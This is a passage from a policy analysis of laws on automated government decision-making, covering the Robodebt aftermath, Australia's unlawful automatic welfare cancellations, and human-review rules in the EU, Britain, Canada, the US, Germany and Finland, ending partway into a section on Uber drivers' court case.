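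Much of Recommendation 17.1 concerns disclosure. If all its disclosure measures had been in place in 2016, somebody would have exposed the averaging sooner, but only after the first letters had gone out. The recommendations most likely to have stopped the scheme beforehand are in other chapters and hardly mention computers. Recommendation 15.1 would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law. Recommendation 15.2 would attach any legal advice on that question to the versions that ministers see. Under Recommendation 16.1, the government would get legal advice on the entire exchange of data between the tax office and the welfare agency.

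The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. For recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, it has so far committed only to considering legislation. The Attorney-General's Department plans to settle its general framework first, then use it to inform the decision about an audit body. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney assesses how well the reforms guard against a repeat and concludes that they protect individual rights better than before and have some untested promise against system-wide harm, but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

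### The Targeted Compliance Framework

In September 2023, two months after Holmes reported, outside lawyers told another department, Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), that it might be cancelling welfare payments unlawfully. DEWR's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who do not complete set tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Contracted employment service providers record failures as demerits. Someone with enough demerits enters a "Penalty Zone" if officials then assess them as capable of doing the tasks. There the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again. Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

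Until April 2022, the only question at the final stage was whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If they had none, the Secretary "must" cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". According to the explanatory memorandum, the aim was to let officials decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day. Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for that person.

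Nobody changed the software. As soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment, and neither the system nor the officials considered the second question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when the Secretary paused them. The system then cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the Act.

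The system left officials no point at which to exercise the discretion that Parliament had given them. It therefore did not help the department that an official had taken part in all 964 cases, or that section 6A allowed the Secretary to use a program.

DEWR's policy staff wanted the amendment to reflect existing practice and expected no changes to the process. They assumed that the department's lawyers knew the system cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" and described a meeting about it as "critically important", but raised nothing further after DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same. Later quality checks could not find the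 error because Services Australia looked for decisions that departed from the law while assuming that the automatic step complied with it. The Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's software tests compared the system with the statute.

After the warning in September 2023, DEWR took almost ten months, until July 2024, to pause most of the cancellations. It received draft legal advice in March 2024 and the final advice that September. The Royal Commission had recommended that a different department, Social Services, finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers.

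The same 2022 Act required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the Secretary had not issued it because the Attorney-General's Department had yet to produce its general framework on automation.

The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), covers compensation. It reports 985 unlawful decisions affecting the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each.

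DEWR had decided to pay only those whose payments an official would not have cancelled after properly considering the matter. The Ombudsman rejected this approach as neither fair nor reasonable, although a person whose payment would have stopped anyway arguably lost nothing. The agencies had cancelled these payments unlawfully, whatever an official might have decided, and people now had to reconstruct their circumstances from as long as three years earlier to prove a loss that the agencies had caused.

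The Ombudsman also examined the decisions that led to the cancellations. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. Asking people about their circumstances can therefore change the outcome. The most common reasons for overturning a failure included medical conditions and confusion about what the person had to do. When a payment was cancelled, Services Australia's template letter gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason, without explaining why the excuse had failed.

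DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The government also set aside $44 million to fix the system, and The Point (2026) reports that most of it will pay for human decision-makers.

### Judgements that agencies should hesitate to automate

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now asks agencies to look for such judgements before it drafts a bill. Its examples include deciding whether:

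- someone is a "fit and proper person"
- someone has made "reasonable efforts"
- someone has appropriate qualifications
- to grant a licence
- to begin an investigation
- a course of action is in the public interest.

The guidance does not forbid automating discretionary or evaluative decisions, but an agency that wants to do so should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will also check whether the bill lets a program make such decisions. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, recommended a stricter rule, that computers make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating a discretion, because the courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it.

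The main legal worry is fettering a discretion. Suppose a statute lets an agency license security guards who are fit and proper persons, and its program refuses anyone with a conviction in the past ten years. Parliament told the agency to judge each applicant, but the program applies a rule that Parliament never made. An applicant convicted of stealing a bicycle at 18 who has worked blamelessly for nine years is refused just like one convicted of assault last month. Publishing the rule would tell applicants what to expect, but the agency would still not have judged them individually.

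"Reasonable efforts" is difficult for a different reason. A program can determine that a job seeker applied for three jobs instead of four, but unless someone asks, the file may never show that the job seeker's child was in hospital.

Officials can also be tired or prejudiced, and two of them may treat identical applicants differently. The Attorney-General's Department counts consistent treatment and less human bias among the benefits of automation. One compromise is to automate only the objective parts of a discretionary decision. For example, a program finds a conviction and its date, and an official decides what they mean for the applicant. That can work as long as the official does not treat the conviction as automatically deciding the case.

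### Where the statute leaves nothing to judge

Many decisions need no human judgement. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment that an agency must approve if the applicant is over 18. A program can read the date of birth from an identity document, calculate the applicant's age as an official would, and approve the payment. If Parliament has authorised automation and the program applies the right test to accurate data, the decision is not unlawful merely because no human made it. The department lists business name registrations and airport SmartGates among the decisions that agencies automate or could automate. Some other countries' laws also permit full automation of certain decisions.

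Housing benefit in Reid's case is close to this category. The limit is $700 a week, and the agency has no power to make exceptions. If its statute contained a clause like section 6A, the agency could lawfully let the program stop benefits without an official, provided that the agency used the correct earnings and gave tenants a fair chance to answer. The decision about Reid would have been lawful if the agency had counted her back pay in the thirteen weeks when she earned it, and the official who pressed "confirm" did not correct that error.

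Even a rule that leaves no discretion can require someone to interpret the facts. Deciding whether a person is over 18 rarely takes interpretation, but deciding whether they earned money in a particular week can, such as when an employer pays arrears, corrects an old mistake or pays a bonus for a whole year. An agency can write a rule for each of these situations, or send the cases its rules do not cover to an official.

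The law can also change while the program stays the same. Before April 2022, the statute said "must", so a system could lawfully cancel a payment automatically once an official had found no reasonable excuse. Automatic cancellation became unlawful when Parliament changed "must" to "may". The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to test a system against the legislation whenever they modify it and to keep monitoring it throughout its life. Nobody had modified this system, so a test triggered only by code changes would not have run.

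## When the law requires a human to review the decision

Reid's housing agency can publish an accurate privacy policy, have clear legal power to automate, and still stop benefits without any official seeing a payslip. Some laws require a person to review an automated decision or make the decision themselves. Whether these laws apply may depend on how seriously the decision affects someone, whether a program made it alone, whether it goes against the person, or whether it relies on sensitive information such as health records. Many laws combine two or three of these conditions.

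The timing of the review matters as much. Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision in its high-impact systems, so someone checks the case before the decision affects the claimant. Britain lets the program's decision take effect and gives the claimant the right to ask for a human to review it. Reid already had something close to the British safeguard, since a second official looked at her payslips when she appealed, but the appeal took eleven weeks.

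### How serious the effect is

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the federal Treasury Board, ranks systems by what they do to people. Before a department uses a program to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Typical effect on people's rights, health or finances | Who may decide |
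|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The program alone |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The program alone |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also define when people intervene during the process. The claimant does not have to ask for any of this.

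The level is set for the system as a whole, not for each case. Most people who wrongly lose housing benefit get it back, along with the payments they missed, so a department could fairly describe the effect of Reid's program as reversible and short-term and put it at Level II. Reid's falling behind on her rent would not change the level.

A department can also lower its risk score through mitigation, such as consulting experts, testing for bias and documenting the system. The questionnaire awards separate points for these measures, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Level III begins just above 50%, so a system that scores 58% drops from Level III to Level II with the reduction, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. The mitigation may be worth having, but documenting the system will not reveal facts about an individual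 case, such as a tenant's wages arriving late.

The directive excludes national security systems and systems that a department is still testing. It also does not bind the provinces, which administer most welfare payments.

The United States has a looser version of the same idea. In 2025, Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that some uses qualify, including deciding who can get or keep federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking to enter the country. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must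 explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Adding a human sign-off does not take a system out of the category. An agency can still argue that the system's output is only a minor input to the decision, and if the agency is right, the special requirements do not apply.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects with a reviewer who did not help develop it, monitor it, and train the people who operate it. They must also provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" and, "when appropriate", give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can use an existing appeal process to meet the review and appeal requirement. These rules do not require an official to examine a case before the decision takes effect.

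The memo has several exceptions:

- Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices.
- A small, short pilot does not have to follow them in full if the chief AI officer certifies it.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who is refused a human review must rely on another law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process.

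### How US agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact use, or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

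NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory contained no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, though appeals are the practice that matters most to someone harmed by a decision.

The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Both agencies may be right, since a tool for managing records seldom decides anything about a person. But each agency judges its own uses, and changing a label takes much less work than setting up an appeal process.

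The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not respond to FedScoop or post an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

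Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had actually had two years to meet them. The inventories also rely on self-reporting, so a completed field shows that an agency says it has an appeal process, but not whether anyone has managed to use it.

State law matters here because the states run much of the country's unemployment insurance, food aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December 2024, New York's governor signed the LOADinG Act. As signed, it required continuing "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems to deliver public assistance or to make decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. The legislature amended the act in February 2025, dealing mainly with a public inventory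 of AI systems and the disclosure of hiring tools. Summaries written in 2024 may therefore misstate what the law now requires of New York agencies.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI uses it lists as "high-risk". These include public authorities' use of AI to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26(2), according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP adds that organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

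These duties make it possible for a person to override the system, but they do not require anyone to look at a particular claim before a benefit stops. A claimant can ask for an explanation of the AI's role, but the act gives no right to have a human reconsider the case.

A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A tool that sorts incoming documents by type could be exempt, but a model that scores claimants for fraud could not, because scoring people on their personal data is profiling.

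The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this list of uses to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. The duties will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that starts scoring claimants in November 2027 and keeps the same design will therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the core obligations did not change.

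Neither the AI Act nor the American memo, M-25-21, would have covered Reid's program. The memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the EU's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. Robodebt's averaging was also a fixed rule, so neither would have covered it. Canada's directive avoids this gap by covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including a simple set of rules.

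### Whether a program decided alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The National Law Review describes it as a prohibition with exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Government agencies mostly rely on the last exception, because a benefit claimant has no contract with the agency and is in a poor position to refuse consent.

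A claimant's right to human intervention depends on which exception applies. If an organisation relies on consent or a contract, Article 22 itself entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as one of these safeguards, but a preamble does not bind a legislature as an article does. In both cases, the person usually has to ask for human intervention, usually after the decision has been made.

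In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* made pointing to an official's signature a less reliable way around Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a customer, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a low score. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

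The court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would owe the customer no explanation, while the lender would owe one without knowing how the score worked.

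Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the people who receive it use it. If a city in the EU buys fraud scores from a company and ends the benefit of nearly everyone who scores above 80, then on the court's reasoning the company's score is probably the decision, and the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If officials instead investigate each high score and find that two-thirds of the claims are legitimate, as happened with the DWP's housing benefit flags, they are clearly not drawing strongly on the score, and the decisions are theirs.

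Reid's agency confirms nearly every proposal, so its conduct looks much more like the lender's than the councils'. But the court ruled on a probability that one company sold to another, while Reid's $910 is simple arithmetic within a single agency. A European court would have to extend the ruling to cover Reid's case, though the worry about evasion applies equally.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups. Member states' governments resisted, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulating among them appeared to drop the change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the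 GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI changes took effect in July, so the 2018 wording continued to apply.

### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026.

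The articles apply to nearly the same decisions as the earlier rules did. They cover significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect, made with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. But an agency no longer needs consent, a contract or a statute to automate these decisions fully, unless sensitive data is involved. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and administrative law still governs its powers.

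In return, the agency must give people information about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The articles set no timing for these safeguards, so an agency can stop a benefit on Monday and hear from the claimant on Thursday. Ministers can make regulations about how and when the safeguards must operate, and could use them to require a pause before a harmful decision takes effect.

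Ministers can also declare by regulation that a particular kind of human step does or does not count as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but no new Act is needed. A government could use this power to decide whether merely clicking "confirm" counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026.

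The same Act has weaker rules for the intelligence services. Under these rules, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The official at Reid's agency had such an opportunity, even though the screen did not show enough information for the official to use it.

### Whether the decision goes against the person

Most of these laws apply the same review requirement to favourable decisions and refusals. This can seem wasteful because people who receive the money they applied for rarely ask for a human review, so some laws make the requirement depend on the outcome.

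Britain's rules for the police require a human to review some fully automated decisions. They cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The police can withhold information from the person, along with the chance to respond, for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This guarantee is stronger in one respect than the general British rule, because the review takes place without a request. But the person may never find out about the review, and then cannot supply a fact that would correct a mistake.

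California has a similar rule for health insurance. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional has to make that judgement, considering, among other things, the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history. The act covers private insurers, including those that run health plans for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If a housing law did the same, Reid's official would have needed access to the payslips before acting.

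Such a rule can also determine how an agency designs its system. Canada's immigration department uses a model to pick out straightforward visitor visa applications and approve part of the assessment automatically, but leaves refusals to officers. Applicants the model does not select wait longer and have their applications assessed by an officer, which is a milder disadvantage than an automatic refusal.

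It can be hard to decide what counts as an adverse decision. Reid's case is clear because she lost a benefit she already had. But an agency might grant a disabled applicant 10 hours of care a week when the applicant asked for 25, and record the decision as an approval. Australian aged care raises the same problem. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were then classified for less support. A law that applies only to refusals would need to say whether they include grants of less than the person asked for or previously had. Otherwise, agencies have a reason to record cuts as approvals.

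### Whether the decision uses sensitive data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions based on "special categories" of data. These include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Such decisions are allowed only if the person explicitly consents or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, suitable safeguards must be in place.

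In Britain, the old prohibition still applies to significant decisions that use special category data, even for only part of the decision. An agency cannot leave such a decision entirely to a program unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing involved or the decision meets a stricter two-part test. The decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the data processing must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. For the police, it is enough that a law requires or authorises the decision.

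Whether an agency uses such data is sometimes unclear. Reid's payroll record contained only her name, her employer and her pay. If it had also listed sick pay, the agency would arguably have been processing information about her health. The question arises more plainly when a benefit includes a disability supplement. British law could allow a fully automated decision about one tenant and forbid it for another, even if the same program processed both on the same night.

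A bar on solely automated decisions does not necessarily require human review. An agency can comply by involving a person meaningfully, relying on an exception, or no longer using the sensitive data. If it drops the data, its decisions may become less accurate, for instance because the program no longer takes a tenant's illness into account.

The AI Act is more specific about biometric identification, in which software matches a face or another physical feature against a database. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is one of the few rules that set a number of reviewers and require them to check the result before it is used. National or EU law can remove the requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, if it considers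 two checks disproportionate. The start date for this rule moved to December 2027 with the others.

### Laws that allow full automation

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement in applying the law. Reid's $700 limit would meet the second condition, but the official's power in the Targeted Compliance Framework would not, because changing "must" to "may" gave the official discretion.

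German law adds a safeguard against the kind of mistake that affected Reid. An authority that decides automatically must consider facts the person provides if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not pick them up. Under tax law, taxpayers can enter an explanation in a dedicated free-text field on their return, which sends the return to an official. The taxpayer can thus trigger a review before the assessment takes effect, without knowing how the program works.

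The safeguard works only if people have a chance to provide information. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an authority to hear someone before it issues a decision that infringes their rights, but allows it to skip the hearing when it issues decisions by automatic means. Reid could not have explained her back pay if the agency had not asked her. A separate rule for German social benefits allows automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A sudden 75% rise in a care worker's reported pay would count as such a reason only if somebody had programmed the system to detect it.

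Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to permit automated decisions in matters that the authority has assessed in advance as needing no case-by-case consideration. The program must follow rules that people wrote beforehand based on the law, which excludes models that learn their own criteria from past cases. When the decision concerns an individual, the person must also be able to ask, free of charge, for a human to reconsider it afterward, unless the authority granted what the person asked for.

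Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 lets an authority make decisions through one official, several officials or automation, and the provision sets no special conditions for automated decisions.

These laws are also examples of the authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. Their weakness is that an authority usually assesses the legal rule and not the data, so it could approve automating the $700 limit and overlook Reid's back pay.

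### Australia's missing general rule

Australia has no general federal law that requires a human to review automated decisions. Safeguards depend on the statute that governs each benefit or permit. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now expects new provisions on automated decisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards, but this does not help claimants under older laws.

Since November 2025, aged care assessors have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a program that classifies the funding an older person can get. They could not override its results. By the time of a Senate inquiry in 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it. The government then offered a fix. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making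 (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament, criticises the fix for applying only in aged care and only to results that are "clearly incorrect". Under that test, an assessor who thinks a result is probably wrong would have to leave it in place.

By contrast, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Section 35a of the German act would forbid an authority from automating such decisions. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argues that the 2026 bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

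In July 2026, the government put the Attorney-General in charge of a framework to regulate automated decisions across federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. It has not committed to requiring human review.

Kate Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill of 7 September 2026 would require not only notices and a right to ask for review but also human oversight, with the power to override, for high-risk decisions. Chaney (2026) also describes a public register of automated systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission.

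The design resembles Canada's for serious decisions and Britain's for the rest, except that Chaney wants a statute, while Canada relies on a policy. In the policy paper behind it, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), Chaney promises "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements", so much would depend on which decisions count as high-risk. A rule that classed only the largest payments as high-risk could leave out a $210 housing benefit like the one Reid needed to pay the rent. The bill is unlikely to pass without the support of the government, which has a majority in the House of Representatives and is preparing its own framework.

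### The rules side by side

An agency comparing its system with these laws needs to check what triggers the requirement for human review, at what stage a person gets involved, and which exceptions it might be relying on without realizing it.

| Law | Trigger | When a human reviews | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score that others draw strongly on | Usually after effect, on request; the authorising statute may set its own safeguards | Consent, contract, or authorisation by law; tighter limits for sensitive data |
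| EU: AI Act | AI for listed high-risk uses, including eligibility for public benefits | Overseers must be able to override; no check of every case, but two people verify a biometric match before action | Narrow procedural tasks without profiling; fixed-rule programs; starts 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older public systems |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request; no set time | Stricter rules for sensitive data; separate rules for police and intelligence services |
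| UK: police | Adverse significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, or without one as soon as practicable if the police withhold the usual safeguards | Police may withhold notice and the chance to respond, for example to protect an investigation |
| Canada: federal directive | Impact level of the system | Before effect at Levels III and IV | Levels I and II; national security; systems in testing |
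| US: M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | "Suitable" oversight, plus review and appeal after effect "when appropriate" | Pilots, waivers, intelligence agencies, fixed-rule programs |
| California: Physicians Make Decisions Act | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | Before effect, by a qualified professional | Approvals fall outside the ban on software |
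| Germany: section 35a | Any discretion or margin of judgement rules out full automation | Before effect where the law leaves a judgement to make; otherwise none required | A legal provision must permit automation; the authority must consider relevant facts the person supplies |
| Finland: Administrative Procedure Act | Need for case-by-case consideration rules out full automation | After effect, free and on request | No review needed if the person got what they asked for |
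| Australia: federal law | No general trigger | Depends on each statute | Chaney's bill would require oversight and override for high-risk decisions |

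## What counts as a real review

Under Britain's rules or Article 22 of the GDPR, Reid could demand that a person reconsider her case only if no person had been meaningfully involved in stopping her benefit. The housing agency would answer that an official confirmed the proposal, and the dispute would then be about whether that confirmation counted as meaningful involvement.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful" human involvement. Its only guidance on the term concerns profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Regulators have had to provide the rest of the guidance.

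European data protection regulators wrote in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes both passages and turns them into practical questions for organisations. The AP adopted the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

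Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its own criteria on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. Under these criteria, a reviewer should look at each decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

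These criteria are a draft that the ICO does not seem to have finalised. Its consultation closed on 29 May, and it planned to issue the final text in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will feed into a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

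### Five elements, applied to Reid

Between them, the British and Dutch regulators look for authority, competence, evidence, time and the right moment. The official who handled Reid's case could have passed or failed on each:

| Element | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official can reject the proposal without asking anyone | The screen offers only "confirm", or rejecting needs a manager's approval |
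| Competence | The official knows that the law counts pay in the weeks the claimant earned it, and that the program divides the total by four | The official knows only how to work through the list |
| Evidence | The official sees the $3,640 record and Reid's earlier pay, and can ask her for payslips | The official sees $910 |
| Time | 40 proposals a day, or about ten minutes each | 400 proposals a day, or about a minute each |
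| Moment | The official looks before Monday, when the benefit stops | An official looks only after Reid appeals |

A "reject" button does not guarantee that a reviewer has the authority to overrule the software. The AP gives the example of a manager whose monitoring software flags an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record. Officials may also hesitate to overrule a program if their superiors punish them harshly for mistakes.

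The ICO's word "discretion" is awkward for a benefit like Reid's, because no official may make an exception to the $700 limit. But an official can still change the result by finding that Reid earned $640, not $910. If "discretion" required more than that, no one could meaningfully review a decision under a fixed rule, even though such decisions are the easiest to check.

A competent reviewer understands both the benefit and the program. The AP expects reviewers to understand in general terms how an algorithm reaches its results, because otherwise they would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give its output. The housing agency could teach its officials the division in five minutes. If the program instead produced an 82% chance of error, they would need to know some statistics and would probably need help. The AP suggests teams that pair people who know the subject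 with people who can evaluate the algorithm. The ICO warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result, so it asks organisations to examine any profiling critically.

The two regulators' texts could lead to different results for Reid because they differ on what evidence a reviewer should consider. The ICO asks the reviewer to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". In Reid's case that is the payroll record, which contains the total of $3,640 and no mention of back pay. An official could open the record, check the division and confirm the wrong result. The Dutch draft goes further and says reviewers should consider everything relevant, including information the person adds. If they have no room to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. The AP gives the example of a blank address field, which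 software might treat as suspicious although the person has a legally protected address. Reid's sudden jump from $2,080 to $3,640 is similar, and one phone call would have explained it.

The ICO does not include the reviewer's time among its criteria, though it does not present them as complete. The AP treats time as essential but sets no minimum, because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. It cites research on social media moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each post. The researcher found it hard to call the moderators decision-makers.

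The ICO is strictest about when the review happens. A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. A human resources manager meets this condition by studying the attendance data before issuing a warning for lateness. A bank fails it if software sets credit limits and a person looks only when the customer objects. Designing the program or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The second official in Reid's case had the payslips and the power to restore her benefit, but reviewed the case eleven weeks too late to make the original decision a human one.

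Neither regulator explains what happens if a reviewer meets four of the five elements. The AP tells readers not to treat its guide as a checklist. A court would probably look at the whole process and ask whether the official could realistically have changed the result. At Reid's agency, the answer is no on the evidence alone.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a claim of human review in three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs under the GDPR for information about the algorithms used to manage, fine and dismiss them. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to public agencies as well as private companies.

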